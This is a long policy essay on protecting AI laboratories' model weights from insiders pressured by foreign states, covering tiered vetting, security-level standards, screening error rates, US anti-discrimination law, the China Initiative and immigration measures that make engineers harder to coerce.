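American firms that handle export-controlled technology usually include screening in a technology control plan. In a July 2026 Just Security article, Khawam and Schnabel list six elements the Commerce Department looks for in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and internal compliance checks.

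A firm with such a plan works out which information is controlled and who needs it, screens and trains those people, and records who opens which files. AI models complicate the last step because they can generate controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want laboratories to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The logs would deter misuse and help firms report accidental violations.

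Their plan for personnel screening depends on how much harm someone could do.

| Employee's work | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for help with weapons or hacking | A review of substantive contacts, such as travel and business ties |
| Moving raw model weights or disabling a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review adapted from SEAD-4, and continuing checks |

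The recruiter on a visa would get only the basic checks, while the engineer in San Francisco would probably get the strictest because she has access to the weights. This concentrates screening where theft would do the most damage. But the tiers are based on access to models, and whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI did not need that access. An executive who votes on releases but does not work with the weights might also get a light check, although a state that wanted a model released would find that executive more useful than most engineers.

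### The SL5 standard and RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights by the attackers each could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND urged AI firms to give fewer people access to weights and to start insider-threat programmes, which look for signs that employees may be harming the firm.

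*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the methods and know-how that improve AI models. These are harder to protect than weights, which a firm can keep on a few guarded servers. An employee may be able to explain a valuable method in a half-hour call, without copying anything.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is writing a standard for firms that want to reach level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, published in March with contributions from senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. It grades jobs within a firm by sensitivity, also on a five-level scale, so level 3 means something different in each document.

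| | Thiergart and colleagues | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the levels rank | Jobs, by the access they give | A firm's defences, by the attacker they could stop |
| Background checks | A "Private SF-86" questionnaire for everyone; interviews at levels 4 and 5 | Screening of new hires from level 3; government-style clearances at level 5 |
| Later checks | New screening every 18 months at level 1, rising to every 13 months at level 5 | Monitoring of behaviour from level 3 |
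| Personal contacts | Staff report foreign contacts from level 3 | Staff report relationships from level 4 |
| Travel | Staff give notice from level 4 | Strict limits on foreign travel from level 4 |

Both groups doubt that a private firm could do enough screening on its own. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that firms may need government help to resist the most capable states. A firm can check court records and interview former colleagues, but it cannot search intelligence files.

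Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that employees planted by a state are hard to detect, and that even government-style clearances are an imperfect defence. They rely more on dividing up information so that nobody can reach all of it. This also helps against coercion, since the firm does not need to know which employee is under pressure. But it makes research harder, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams.

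The RAND proposals rest on expert judgement, drawn partly from eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, not on trials of how many insiders each measure stops. The experts agreed that insiders were among the main risks, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures, which at level 5 include on-site living quarters, were worth the damage to a firm's work.

### What laboratories and the government do now

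In November, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Financial Times investigation into how technology companies defend themselves against spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. It also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices.

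Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it vets employees strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

None of the three companies is known to have published how many applicants its vetting rejects, or what it does when a check finds that an applicant has close relatives in China. In the public cases, monitoring has detected more than hiring checks have. Google noticed some of Linwei Ding's uploads about 19 months after he began, and OpenAI staff found the recorder behind the television. But criminal cases would not show how many people hiring checks had kept out.

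The US government has offered to help willing AI companies protect the most advanced AI. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed a week before the June order against Anthropic's models, required the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships for this within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" threat warnings, joint security tests and help with vetting staff.

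The deadline was October 3. It is not publicly known whether any agency has begun vetting laboratory staff. The memorandum makes help with vetting optional, so the agencies could have met the deadline without providing it.

### California's background-check law

In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that state law prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer and a co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. He singled out California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which matters here because most leading AI firms are headquartered in the state.

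Under the act, an employer that wants an outside investigator's report on someone must tell the person, get written consent and let them ask for a copy. Lyons objected that a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. A copy could show a spy what investigators had noticed and how to avoid detection next time. He wants Congress to override the law and give technology companies federal authority to run these checks.

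The act allows checks but makes secret ones difficult. Its notice and consent rules have an exception for suspected wrongdoing, so a firm that thinks an engineer is copying files can have her investigated without warning her. The act mainly affects routine checks on people nobody suspects, where the case for secrecy is weakest.

Employees have good reasons to want these rights. An investigator can confuse two people who share a common Chinese name, or mistake a cousin's employer for a military institute. An engineer who never sees the report cannot correct it, and if she loses an H-1B job because of it, she may have to leave the country. Vetting also depends on honest answers, which people are less likely to give to an employer that investigates them secretly.

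The government's own practice weakens the argument for secrecy. The applicant Judge Coacher refused had a representative and had received a written statement of the concerns 19 months before the decision. Officials can withhold classified details from such statements, and a laboratory could similarly protect a confidential source without hiding the whole check.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest a narrower change than Lyons does, in which Congress could override only the law's procedural requirements, and only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. They also suggest that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. That would protect intelligence sources, but neither the engineer nor her employer could tell whether the recommendation was based on a mistake.

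### How often a warning would be right

Screening mistakes matter because very few employees are likely to be under pressure at any one time. Suppose a state is pressuring two of an AI firm's 1,000 staff. The firm's screening catches 80 percent of people under pressure and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, and the table includes fractions of people because it shows averages.

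| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Not under pressure | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| All staff | 51.5 | 948.5 | 1,000 |

The firm flags about 52 people, of whom fewer than two are under pressure, so the chance that a flagged employee is under pressure is about 3 percent (1.6 ÷ 51.5). That is about 15 times the chance for an employee picked at random, so the screening is informative. But if the firm dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose about 50 people who were under no pressure.

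Catching both people under pressure would barely raise the share of correct warnings, to only 4 percent. For half the warnings to be correct at the original detection rate, the firm would have to cut false alarms from 5 percent of unaffected staff to about 0.16 percent.

Graduated vetting helps more. Suppose one of the two people under pressure is among the 50 employees who can access the model weights, since a state has the most reason to threaten someone with that access. Screening only those 50 would flag about three people, each with roughly a one-in-four chance of being under pressure, but it would miss the other person, who would not be screened.

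A warning is therefore a reason to talk to an employee or look more closely at her access, but a poor reason to dismiss her. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026) gives an example of the harm a wrong decision can do. In the 1950s the US government detained and deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because it feared that he supported the Chinese Communist Party. He went on to build China's missile and space programmes.

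Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often real vetting identifies people under pressure. Officials rarely learn whether they were right to refuse someone, because a person without access has no secrets to betray, but they do discover some of the people they wrongly approved. For example, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994, passed two polygraph tests during those years.

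The polygraph is one of the few screening tools for which researchers have estimated error rates. In 2003 the National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom were spies. It calculated that, even on generous assumptions about accuracy, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people.

Evidence about particular warning signs is also weak. Donovan, who used to work on research security at the White House, notes that the link between hiding foreign ties and espionage has been hard to establish in court. Katherine Herbig counted 209 American spies since 1947, which is few compared with the millions of people who have held clearances. That could mean that vetting keeps spies out or deters them, or that very few people would spy even without it.

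### Pressure that begins after hiring

A check at hiring cannot detect threats made later. Constantin reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they joined.

The usual answer is to repeat the checks. Under the SL5 draft, a firm would screen each employee again every 13 to 18 months. If pressure began at a random time between two checks, the next check would come six and a half to nine months later on average, and the employee could copy files in that time. The next check might also find nothing new, since the engineer would already have listed her parents in Shanghai at the first one.

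Monitoring can work faster because it does not require knowing an employee's motive. It can flag an unusual download whether the employee wants money or fears for her mother. But it is much less likely to catch an engineer who approves a safety test result she would otherwise have rejected, because approving results is part of her normal work.

The employee herself is therefore the best source on whether she is being threatened. Under the clearance guidelines, promptly reporting threats counts in a person's favour, but officials may suspend her access while they investigate. Lyons proposes protecting, rather than prosecuting, Chinese researchers who report coercion and cooperate. Without such assurance, employees whose firm asks about foreign contacts will mostly report the harmless ones.

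### When the host government does the vetting

Government vetting would give US officials another way to pressure foreign staff. An engineer who already needs their approval to stay in the country would also need it to do her job, and she would have given them a list of her relatives, debts and foreign contacts. NSPM-11 does not protect her, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. One of the officials in charge of the partnerships is the Secretary of War, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court when Trump signed the memorandum.

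Supporters can reply that the partnerships are voluntary and that the government already has most of this power. Visa applicants tell it about their relatives, travel and social media accounts. In June, officials also showed that they could bar foreign staff from a model without vetting anyone. Intelligence agencies also know things that private investigators can't find out, such as which recruiters work for a foreign intelligence service.

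This reply is fairly convincing for people on temporary visas. It is weaker for green card holders and citizens, because officials have much less immigration leverage over them and vetting would create a new way to threaten their jobs. The partnerships are also voluntary only for the firm. An employee whose firm joins one may have to accept the vetting or give up the work.

Agencies could provide much of the benefit of screening with less of the danger. They could warn AI firms about known intelligence officers and let the firms make decisions about employees. If agencies did assess individuals, they could work to a deadline, give reasons and not share the results with immigration officers. A firm might still hesitate to ignore advice from a government department that buys its products.

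Vetting files can also help a home government put pressure on staff. In 2015 US officials disclosed that hackers, whom they linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. An SF-86 lists an applicant's close relatives, including those abroad, so anyone who stole a laboratory's private version would know whom to threaten. This is a reason to require a detailed questionnaire only from the few people with the most dangerous access, as Khawam and Schnabel propose, rather than from everyone, as in the SL5 draft.

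## Discrimination law and the case for and against exclusion

An AI firm that does not trust its screening to detect an employee who is being threatened could simply keep all Chinese nationals away from its model weights. Whether US law allows this depends on the employee's immigration status, whether the firm refuses to hire her or only restricts her work, and whether the government has ordered the restriction.

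### Citizenship status

Congress banned citizenship-status discrimination (8 U.S.C. 1324b) in 1986, in the same law that began punishing employers for hiring people without permission to work. The ban reflects concern for American workers as well as for immigrants with permission to work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch*.

US law bans discrimination based on citizenship status in hiring, firing and paid recruitment. The ban, in the U.S. Code section *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most green card holders. It does not protect people on an H-1B, an O-1 or student work permission, so a firm that turns away an H-1B worker because of her status does not violate it. If the ban covered these workers, every employer that declined to sponsor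 a visa could face a claim.

Green card holders lose the protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which for most people happens after five years. Neither China nor India allows dual nationality, so some of their citizens put off naturalising. Five and a half years after getting her green card, an engineer who has kept her Chinese passport to make visiting her parents easier may find that an employer can lawfully reject her for not being American.

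An employer may restrict a job by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A laboratory could therefore keep foreigners off work under a military contract that required US citizens, but it could not do so because of its own security policy alone. An employer may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified foreigner, but this is little help when few other candidates are as qualified as the foreign researcher.

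### National origin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers more kinds of decision. Employers with at least 15 staff may not discriminate by national origin in hiring, firing, pay or working conditions (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*). Visa holders can rely on it too, but national origin is not the same as citizenship.

The Supreme Court distinguished citizenship from national origin in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co* (1973). Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, had applied for a job as a seamstress with a clothing manufacturer that did not hire foreigners. The majority held that national origin means the country where a person was born or from which her ancestors came. Because more than 96 percent of the workers at the company's San Antonio division were of Mexican ancestry, the majority concluded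 that the company had rejected Espinoza for her citizenship and not her origin. Justice William Douglas, the only dissenter, argued that a ban on foreigners favours the native-born because only people born abroad are foreigners.

A laboratory that barred all foreigners from accessing its model weights would resemble the employer in *Espinoza*, but one that barred only Chinese citizens would face greater legal risk. The Supreme Court said in that case that an employer could not hire foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background while refusing those of Mexican ancestry, or use a citizenship test as a pretext for excluding people by national origin. The laboratory could argue that it considers only citizenship and would admit a Chinese-born British citizen. *Fortino v. Quasar* (1991) gives that argument some support. A federal appeals court let a Japanese-owned company favour Japanese citizens on temporary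 assignment, although it relied partly on a treaty that gave such companies the right to choose their executives.

The engineer can sue under Title VII even if she keeps her job and pay. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker who challenges a transfer must show only "some harm" to the terms of her employment, and the harm doesn't have to be serious. Losing access to the model she was hired to work on would probably be enough.

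Title VII's national security exception applies only when a federal security programme, set up under a statute or executive order, imposes a requirement for a job and the worker has not met it. A refused clearance is the usual example. The EEOC (2026) will not review the substance of a federal agency's security decision, but it will consider whether the agency suspended a clearance in a discriminatory way. A private firm that writes its own rule against Chinese nationals cannot use the exception, because the requirement is not federal. Nor can it argue that the rule is a business necessity, because Title VII does not allow that defence for intentional discrimination.

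### Visa holders' right to make contracts

A visa holder may have a better claim under Section 1981, a post-Civil War civil rights law. It gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens", and Congress later clarified that this covers the terms of an existing contract. In *Espinoza*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the law forbids private employers to discriminate against foreigners, because nobody had raised the issue in the lower courts.

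Appeals courts have since disagreed about how far Section 1981 protects foreigners. The court that covers Texas rejected their claims against private companies in 1987, but the court that covers California has held that the law protects them. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the latter court extended the same reasoning to an American who alleged that Meta preferred to hire visa holders because it could pay them less.

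Workers can win larger awards under Section 1981, which has no cap on damages, than under Title VII, which limits emotional distress and punitive damages to $300,000 per person, even against the largest employers. California's employment regulations go further and forbid discrimination based on immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it.

### Employers that misread the export rules

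The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the export rules contain no hiring requirements. At most, an employer needs a licence for staff who count as foreign persons. Many employers have wrongly believed that export law determined whom they could hire.

The department advises employers to ask about citizenship only when a job involves controlled items, to explain why they are asking, and to keep these questions separate from Form I-9, which is used to check every new employee's permission to work. Workers may choose which valid documents to show for that form, and an employer that asks for a particular one because of a worker's status breaks the law.

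| Employer | What the department concluded | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance, 2018 | The law firm kept non-citizens and dual citizens off 36 jobs reviewing documents | $132,000 |
| Setpoint Systems, 2018 | It hired only citizens for work under the arms-export rules | $17,457 |
| Honda Aircraft, 2019 | At least 25 job postings demanded a particular citizenship status | $44,626 |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2021 | It considered only citizens for 12 mechanics' jobs | $37,008 |
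| General Motors, 2023 | It made green card holders show foreign passports before they could start | $365,000 |

All five employers settled, so no judge ruled on these conclusions. General Motors had combined its export check with the Form I-9, and the Justice Department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from newly hired non-citizens for almost two years. Aerojet Rocketdyne also thought that some of its government contracts required workers to be citizens, but the Justice Department found that they did not. The Justice Department said Honda had misread the export rules as a limit on hiring.

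The Clifford Chance case is the closest to what a nervous AI laboratory might do. The firm took three people off a project because of their citizenship status, and the Justice Department made it offer them lost wages. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under* (2019) reports that the department did not accept good faith as a defence.

These penalties are small next to those for breaking export law, which can include 20 years in prison. A compliance officer who is unsure whether a green card holder may see a file therefore has a strong incentive to deny access. The incentive would be stronger at an AI laboratory, where people cannot always predict whether a model's answer will contain controlled information.

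### Enforcement since 2025

The largest case of this kind ended without a ruling. In August 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX, the rocket company, of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying and refusing to hire them, while falsely claiming that export law allowed it to employ only citizens and green card holders. SpaceX won an order that blocked the case by arguing that the department's in-house judges were unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* (2025).

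In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, the department moved to drop the case. Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) noted that Elon Musk's companies had faced several regulatory threats under the previous administration. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*, the judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so the department cannot bring the same claims again.

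The department had by then relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, which pursues employers that prefer temporary visa holders to Americans. "American workers seeking jobs in their own country deserve priority," Attorney General Pamela Bondi said in a Justice Department announcement. The department's *Settlements and Lawsuits* lists 23 settlements for 2024, none of which concerned a preference for visa holders. It lists 17 between the relaunch and July 2026, and 12 of those concerned such a preference or otherwise protected American workers.

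The other five protected non-citizens. Four were about document checks, and the fifth, in November 2025, was with Jonal Laboratories, which had limited jobs to citizens and green card holders without a valid reason. The department therefore still enforces the older reading of the law, but it now spends most of its effort on the opposite problem.

In August 2026 OpenAI became the thirteenth employer to settle under the initiative, agreeing to pay $3.2 million over fewer than ten jobs it had advertised to sponsor foreign staff for green cards. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, the company left the jobs off its careers website, required applications by post and advertised on the radio late at night. In 2021 Facebook paid about $14 million over similar practices, and in 2023 Apple agreed to pay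 up to $25 million, so the concern predates the present administration.

The EEOC also changed direction in February 2025, when its acting chair, Andrea Lucas, warned employers against preferring foreign workers to Americans. Two months later, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral rules that harm one group more than another.

A laboratory that denied Chinese visa holders access to its model weights would probably have little to fear from federal officials at present, but its employees could still sue under Section 1981. They generally have four years to do so and don't need the government's permission.

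### Three engineers and one rule

Suppose a San Francisco lab bars Chinese nationals from accessing its model weights. The government has not asked it to, and no export rule covers the weights, as has been the case for Anthropic's models since the June order ended. Three engineers born in Shanghai want to work on the model.

| | Chinese citizen on an H-1B | Chinese citizen with a two-year-old green card | Naturalised American |
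|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule exclude her? | Yes | Yes | Not unless the firm goes by birthplace |
| Citizenship-status claim if the firm refuses to hire her | No | Yes | Yes |
| Citizenship-status claim if it hires her but withholds the weights | No | No | No |
| National-origin claim under Title VII | Uncertain | Uncertain | Strong |
| Section 1981 claim in California | Good | Good | Good, based on her ancestry |
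| Licence needed if the government controlled the weights for China | Yes | No | No |

The green card holder has a clear claim if the laboratory turns her down for the job. If she already works there and loses only her access, the 1986 ban does not apply, because it covers hiring and firing but not assignments. She would have to argue that a rule against Chinese citizens is really a rule against people of Chinese origin, or sue under Section 1981.

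The H-1B holder has no claim under the 1986 ban in either situation. A Commerce Department licence requirement would weaken her remaining claims, because the laboratory could cite it in its defence. The laboratory could not use that requirement to justify excluding the green card holder.

Changing citizenship does not always solve the problem for someone on a visa. If the H-1B holder had become British before she moved to California, the Commerce Department would treat her as British. But the State Department would also treat her as Chinese, because its arms-export rules count every country where a person has ever been a citizen or permanent resident (Vedder Price, *Navigating Export Compliance and Anti-Discrimination*, 2019).

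If the laboratory extended its rule to the naturalised American, it would be judging her by her birthplace, which Title VII most plainly forbids. Refusing to hire her could also break the 1986 ban. In 2024 Riata Corporate Group agreed to pay a $4,610 penalty and $22,400 in lost wages and benefits after it had stopped considering an applicant when it learned that she was a naturalised citizen.

The law therefore gives the firmest protection to the engineer whom a passport rule misses, and the least to the H-1B holder.

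### What exclusion would gain

Supporters of a nationality rule can point to China's powers over its citizens and to the inability of screening to detect a threat that police have not yet made. Wrongly excluding an engineer is also much easier to remedy than wrongly employing one who copies a model, because the firm can apologise and compensate the excluded engineer, but nobody can recall the copy. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) argues that science in general loses much of the benefit of openness if incentives or coercion lead foreign researchers to follow different rules.

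Citizenship only partly indicates who is vulnerable to pressure, because a government can threaten an engineer's relatives whatever passport the engineer holds. A rule excluding Chinese citizens would bar an engineer with no family in China but admit a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai.

The premise about screening is sound, but nationality is itself a screening test, and a cruder one. How much excluding Chinese nationals would help depends on how much more likely they are than their colleagues to steal the weights, which nobody knows. Suppose that 50 engineers can copy the weights, that 10 of them are Chinese nationals, and that each of the other 40 has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that people act independently.

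| Who has access | Yearly chance of theft if Chinese nationals are ten times as likely to steal | If they are twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| 50 people, with the 10 Chinese nationals replaced | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 people, 2 of them Chinese nationals | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 people, none of them Chinese nationals | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Exclusion greatly reduces the risk if the difference between the groups is large, but achieves almost nothing if it is small. Giving fewer people access works better in both cases, though adding exclusion would reduce the risk further. The table also overstates the benefit of exclusion because it assumes that China would not respond. A state that could no longer use its own citizens could pay someone else, as Saudi Arabia paid Ahmad Abouammo, an American employee of Twitter.

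The theft of a model's weights could not be undone, but their value to the thief would fall with time. Chinese developers are some months behind the leading American ones, so a stolen model would help them only until their own work caught up. Even a temporary gain could matter greatly if the model could help someone build a weapon. That risk is a good reason to guard the weights closely, but it applies equally to theft by hackers, which a rule about employees would not prevent.

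### What exclusion would cost

Opponents argue that nationality is weak evidence about any one person, that exclusion drives good researchers to competitors, and that people who feel under suspicion stop telling their employers about approaches from abroad.

Opponents of exclusion are right that nationality is a poor guide to individuals. Even under the table's more alarming assumption, 99 of every 100 Chinese nationals would steal nothing that year. But a weak predictor can still be worth using when the harm is great enough, and foreign-born people are over-represented among known spies. Opponents therefore also need their other two arguments.

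The United States depends on foreign researchers. About 58 percent of its computer scientists and mathematicians with doctorates were born abroad, according to figures that the National Academies cite. Of the Chinese citizens who earned US doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019, 83 percent were still in the country in 2023, according to National Science Foundation data. Simon (2026) cites these data in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. Simon argues that broad restrictions would push such people away and speed up China's efforts to do without American training.

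These figures show how much the country could lose, but not how much it would lose from a rule about model weights. An engineer who lost access to the weights might stay and work on something else. Simon himself accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas, and the weights of a leading model could well be one. He objects to restrictions that spread from a few sensitive jobs to everyone with a particular passport.

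If only one laboratory adopted the rule, its Chinese engineers could move to a competitor. The laboratory would lose their skills, though the country would not. The risk to the United States would be much the same, because the engineers would have access to the competitor's weights.

The argument about reporting has the least direct evidence, because nobody has compared how often employees report approaches at firms with and without such a rule. One espionage case shows why an employee's cooperation matters. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, cultivated an engineer at the aircraft-engine maker GE Aviation who had travelled to China to give a talk. After the FBI confronted the engineer, he helped it lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him, and a US court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. The engineer had not come forward himself, but the case depended on his willingness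 to work with the people who suspected him.

### The China Initiative

The best evidence on the effects of suspicion comes from the Justice Department's China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. The initiative is an imperfect test of exclusion because it prosecuted people and did not bar anyone from a job. But like a nationality rule, it treated connections to one country as a reason for closer scrutiny.

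The department never published a complete list of cases or defined what belonged on it. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* compiled its own list of 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The low conviction rate makes the programme look weaker than it was, because many defendants were hackers and others in China whom US courts could not try. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned "research integrity", usually an academic accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations.

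Several of the academic cases collapsed:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, faced charges of hiding his ties to a Beijing university. His first jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021. Knox News reported from the trial that an FBI agent had earlier pressed Hu to spy for the United States.
- Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the positions in question.
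- A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

Other prosecutions succeeded, including Xu's. In 2021 a jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist, of stealing secrets about coatings for drinks cans to start a company in China. A jury also convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about payments from a Chinese university. The initiative did better when investigators had evidence of theft or deceit by a particular person than when they started with someone's connections and looked for an offence.

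In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Yu Xie and colleagues measured the effect on other scientists. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. About 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent intended to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

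The respondents chose to answer, and the researchers recruited them with the help of a group that campaigned against the initiative, so frightened scientists may be over-represented. Respondents who thought about leaving also may not do so. Xie and colleagues traced the addresses on millions of scientific papers and found that more Chinese-born scientists were moving from the United States to China, but this trend had begun well before 2018. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities could explain part of it. In 2023, 83 percent of recent doctoral graduates remained, only a little below the 85 to 95 percent that Simon reports for earlier years.

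There is therefore good evidence of fear, but not of a mass departure. The fear may matter more to an AI firm worried about coercion, because scientists who would rather give up federal money than risk an investigation are unlikely to call the FBI when a Chinese official calls their parents. This is an inference, since the survey did not ask about such calls. An engineer might trust her employer more than she trusts the government, but she would have a reason not to if the firm had just barred her from its model weights because of her citizenship.

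Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no bias in the department's decisions, but that the programme's name and the cases grouped under it had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

Some members of Congress want to revive the Justice Department's China Initiative. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 to create a similar programme, named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take up the bill. House appropriators again called for a revival in 2025. The department is not known to have relaunched the initiative, and has prosecuted thefts from AI companies without it. Two years after the initiative ended, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with stealing Google's chip secrets, and they won a conviction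 with evidence of what he had copied.

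## Making employees harder to pressure

An AI firm can also protect itself by giving its engineers less to fear from a government and by arranging its work so that a frightened engineer cannot do much damage alone. Neither measure requires the firm to sort engineers by citizenship.

### A more secure right to stay

The simplest step is to begin green card sponsorship as soon as someone joins. If a firm waits three years to file for an engineer born in India, it typically adds about three years to her time in the queue. Filing early involves legal fees and weakens the firm's hold over her, because once officials have approved its petition she can normally keep her place in the queue if she moves to a competitor. The firm must also make a genuine effort to recruit Americans for the job, and a firm that fails to do so could face a case like the one OpenAI settled for $3.2 million.

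Early filing fails if the government stops processing the firm's applications. The October suspension of Microsoft and Adobe left sponsored workers unsure what would happen to their applications (Sellers, *U.S. freezes green card applications at Microsoft, Adobe and more*, 2026). The administration opened investigations into nine universities the same day (Reuters, *US freezes green card applications from Microsoft, major IT firms over alleged*, 2026). Laboratories recruit many of their junior staff from universities, so trouble with student visas could affect future employees before a firm can sponsor them.

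Some engineers can apply for a green card without an employer. People of extraordinary ability can file their own petitions, and so can people with advanced degrees whose work officials consider in the national interest. Neither group needs the Labor Department's certification. A firm can pay the lawyer, and dismissal would not end the application. These routes suit eminent researchers better than new graduates, and Indians who use the national-interest route still face a long queue.

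A green card does not protect relatives who stay abroad. US citizenship can help protect parents, because an adult citizen can sponsor them for green cards that have no annual limit. A green card holder cannot sponsor parents. A naturalised engineer could bring her parents from Shanghai, if they wanted to come and China let them leave. Her brother would be much harder to protect, because siblings of citizens wait well over a decade for a green card.

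Visas that do not depend on one employer help people with temporary status. The UK's Global Talent visa is for people whom an approved body, such as the Royal Society, recognises as leaders or potential leaders in their field. Holders need no sponsor and can change jobs or start a company. Since 2019, Canada has let foreign workers whose employers abuse them apply for an open work permit. In the United States, a 2017 regulation created a one-year permit to work for any employer, but only for people in the green card queue who face "compelling circumstances", such as retaliation. These visas and permits protect workers from their employers better than from the state, which can still refuse renewal.

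In 2024 Australia gave sponsored workers a grace period of up to 180 days to find a new employer, three times as long as the United States allows. An American firm can give its workers part of this benefit by promising long paid notice, because US officials normally count the 60 days from the last day of paid employment. Four months' notice would give an engineer about six months in all. If the firm extended the promise to people who resign over safety, visa holders would risk less by protesting. But officials might argue that someone on paid leave is no longer really employed.

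The lawyer who handles an engineer's visa often also represents her employer. If the engineer tells the firm's lawyers that an official has offered to speed up her case, the firm usually decides whether that conversation stays confidential, and it could later give her account to the government. The firm can avoid this conflict by paying for an outside lawyer who represents only her. That lawyer could also tell her whether a delay is unusual and sue if it becomes unreasonable.

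### Offices abroad

A firm can offer an engineer the same job in another country. Microsoft is the best-documented example in AI, although most of the public information concerns staff leaving China, not the United States.

In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing was seeking visas to move some of its best AI researchers to Vancouver (TechNode, *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada*, 2023). The plan reportedly involved 20 to 40 people. According to Techcouver (2023), it was mainly meant to keep Chinese companies from hiring them and to respond to tension between the United States and China, but researchers also worried about harassment by the authorities. Some turned down offers from Chinese internet companies and applied to move to Canada.

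Microsoft disputed the report and said that staff from its laboratories around the world would work in Vancouver (Hemmadi, 2023, *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver*). The new laboratory opened, and Microsoft added it to its research website in December 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). The case is reasonable evidence that some AI researchers considered pressure from their home government when deciding where to work, but it doesn't show how many moved for that reason.

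In May 2024 Microsoft made a larger relocation offer to AI staff in China, with destinations including the US, Australia and Ireland. The Wall Street Journal put the number of staff who received it at 700 to 800, according to Feng and Pan's *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas amid rising US-China tensions*. The staff had until June 7 to decide. Microsoft said that moving was optional and that people who stayed could keep their jobs.

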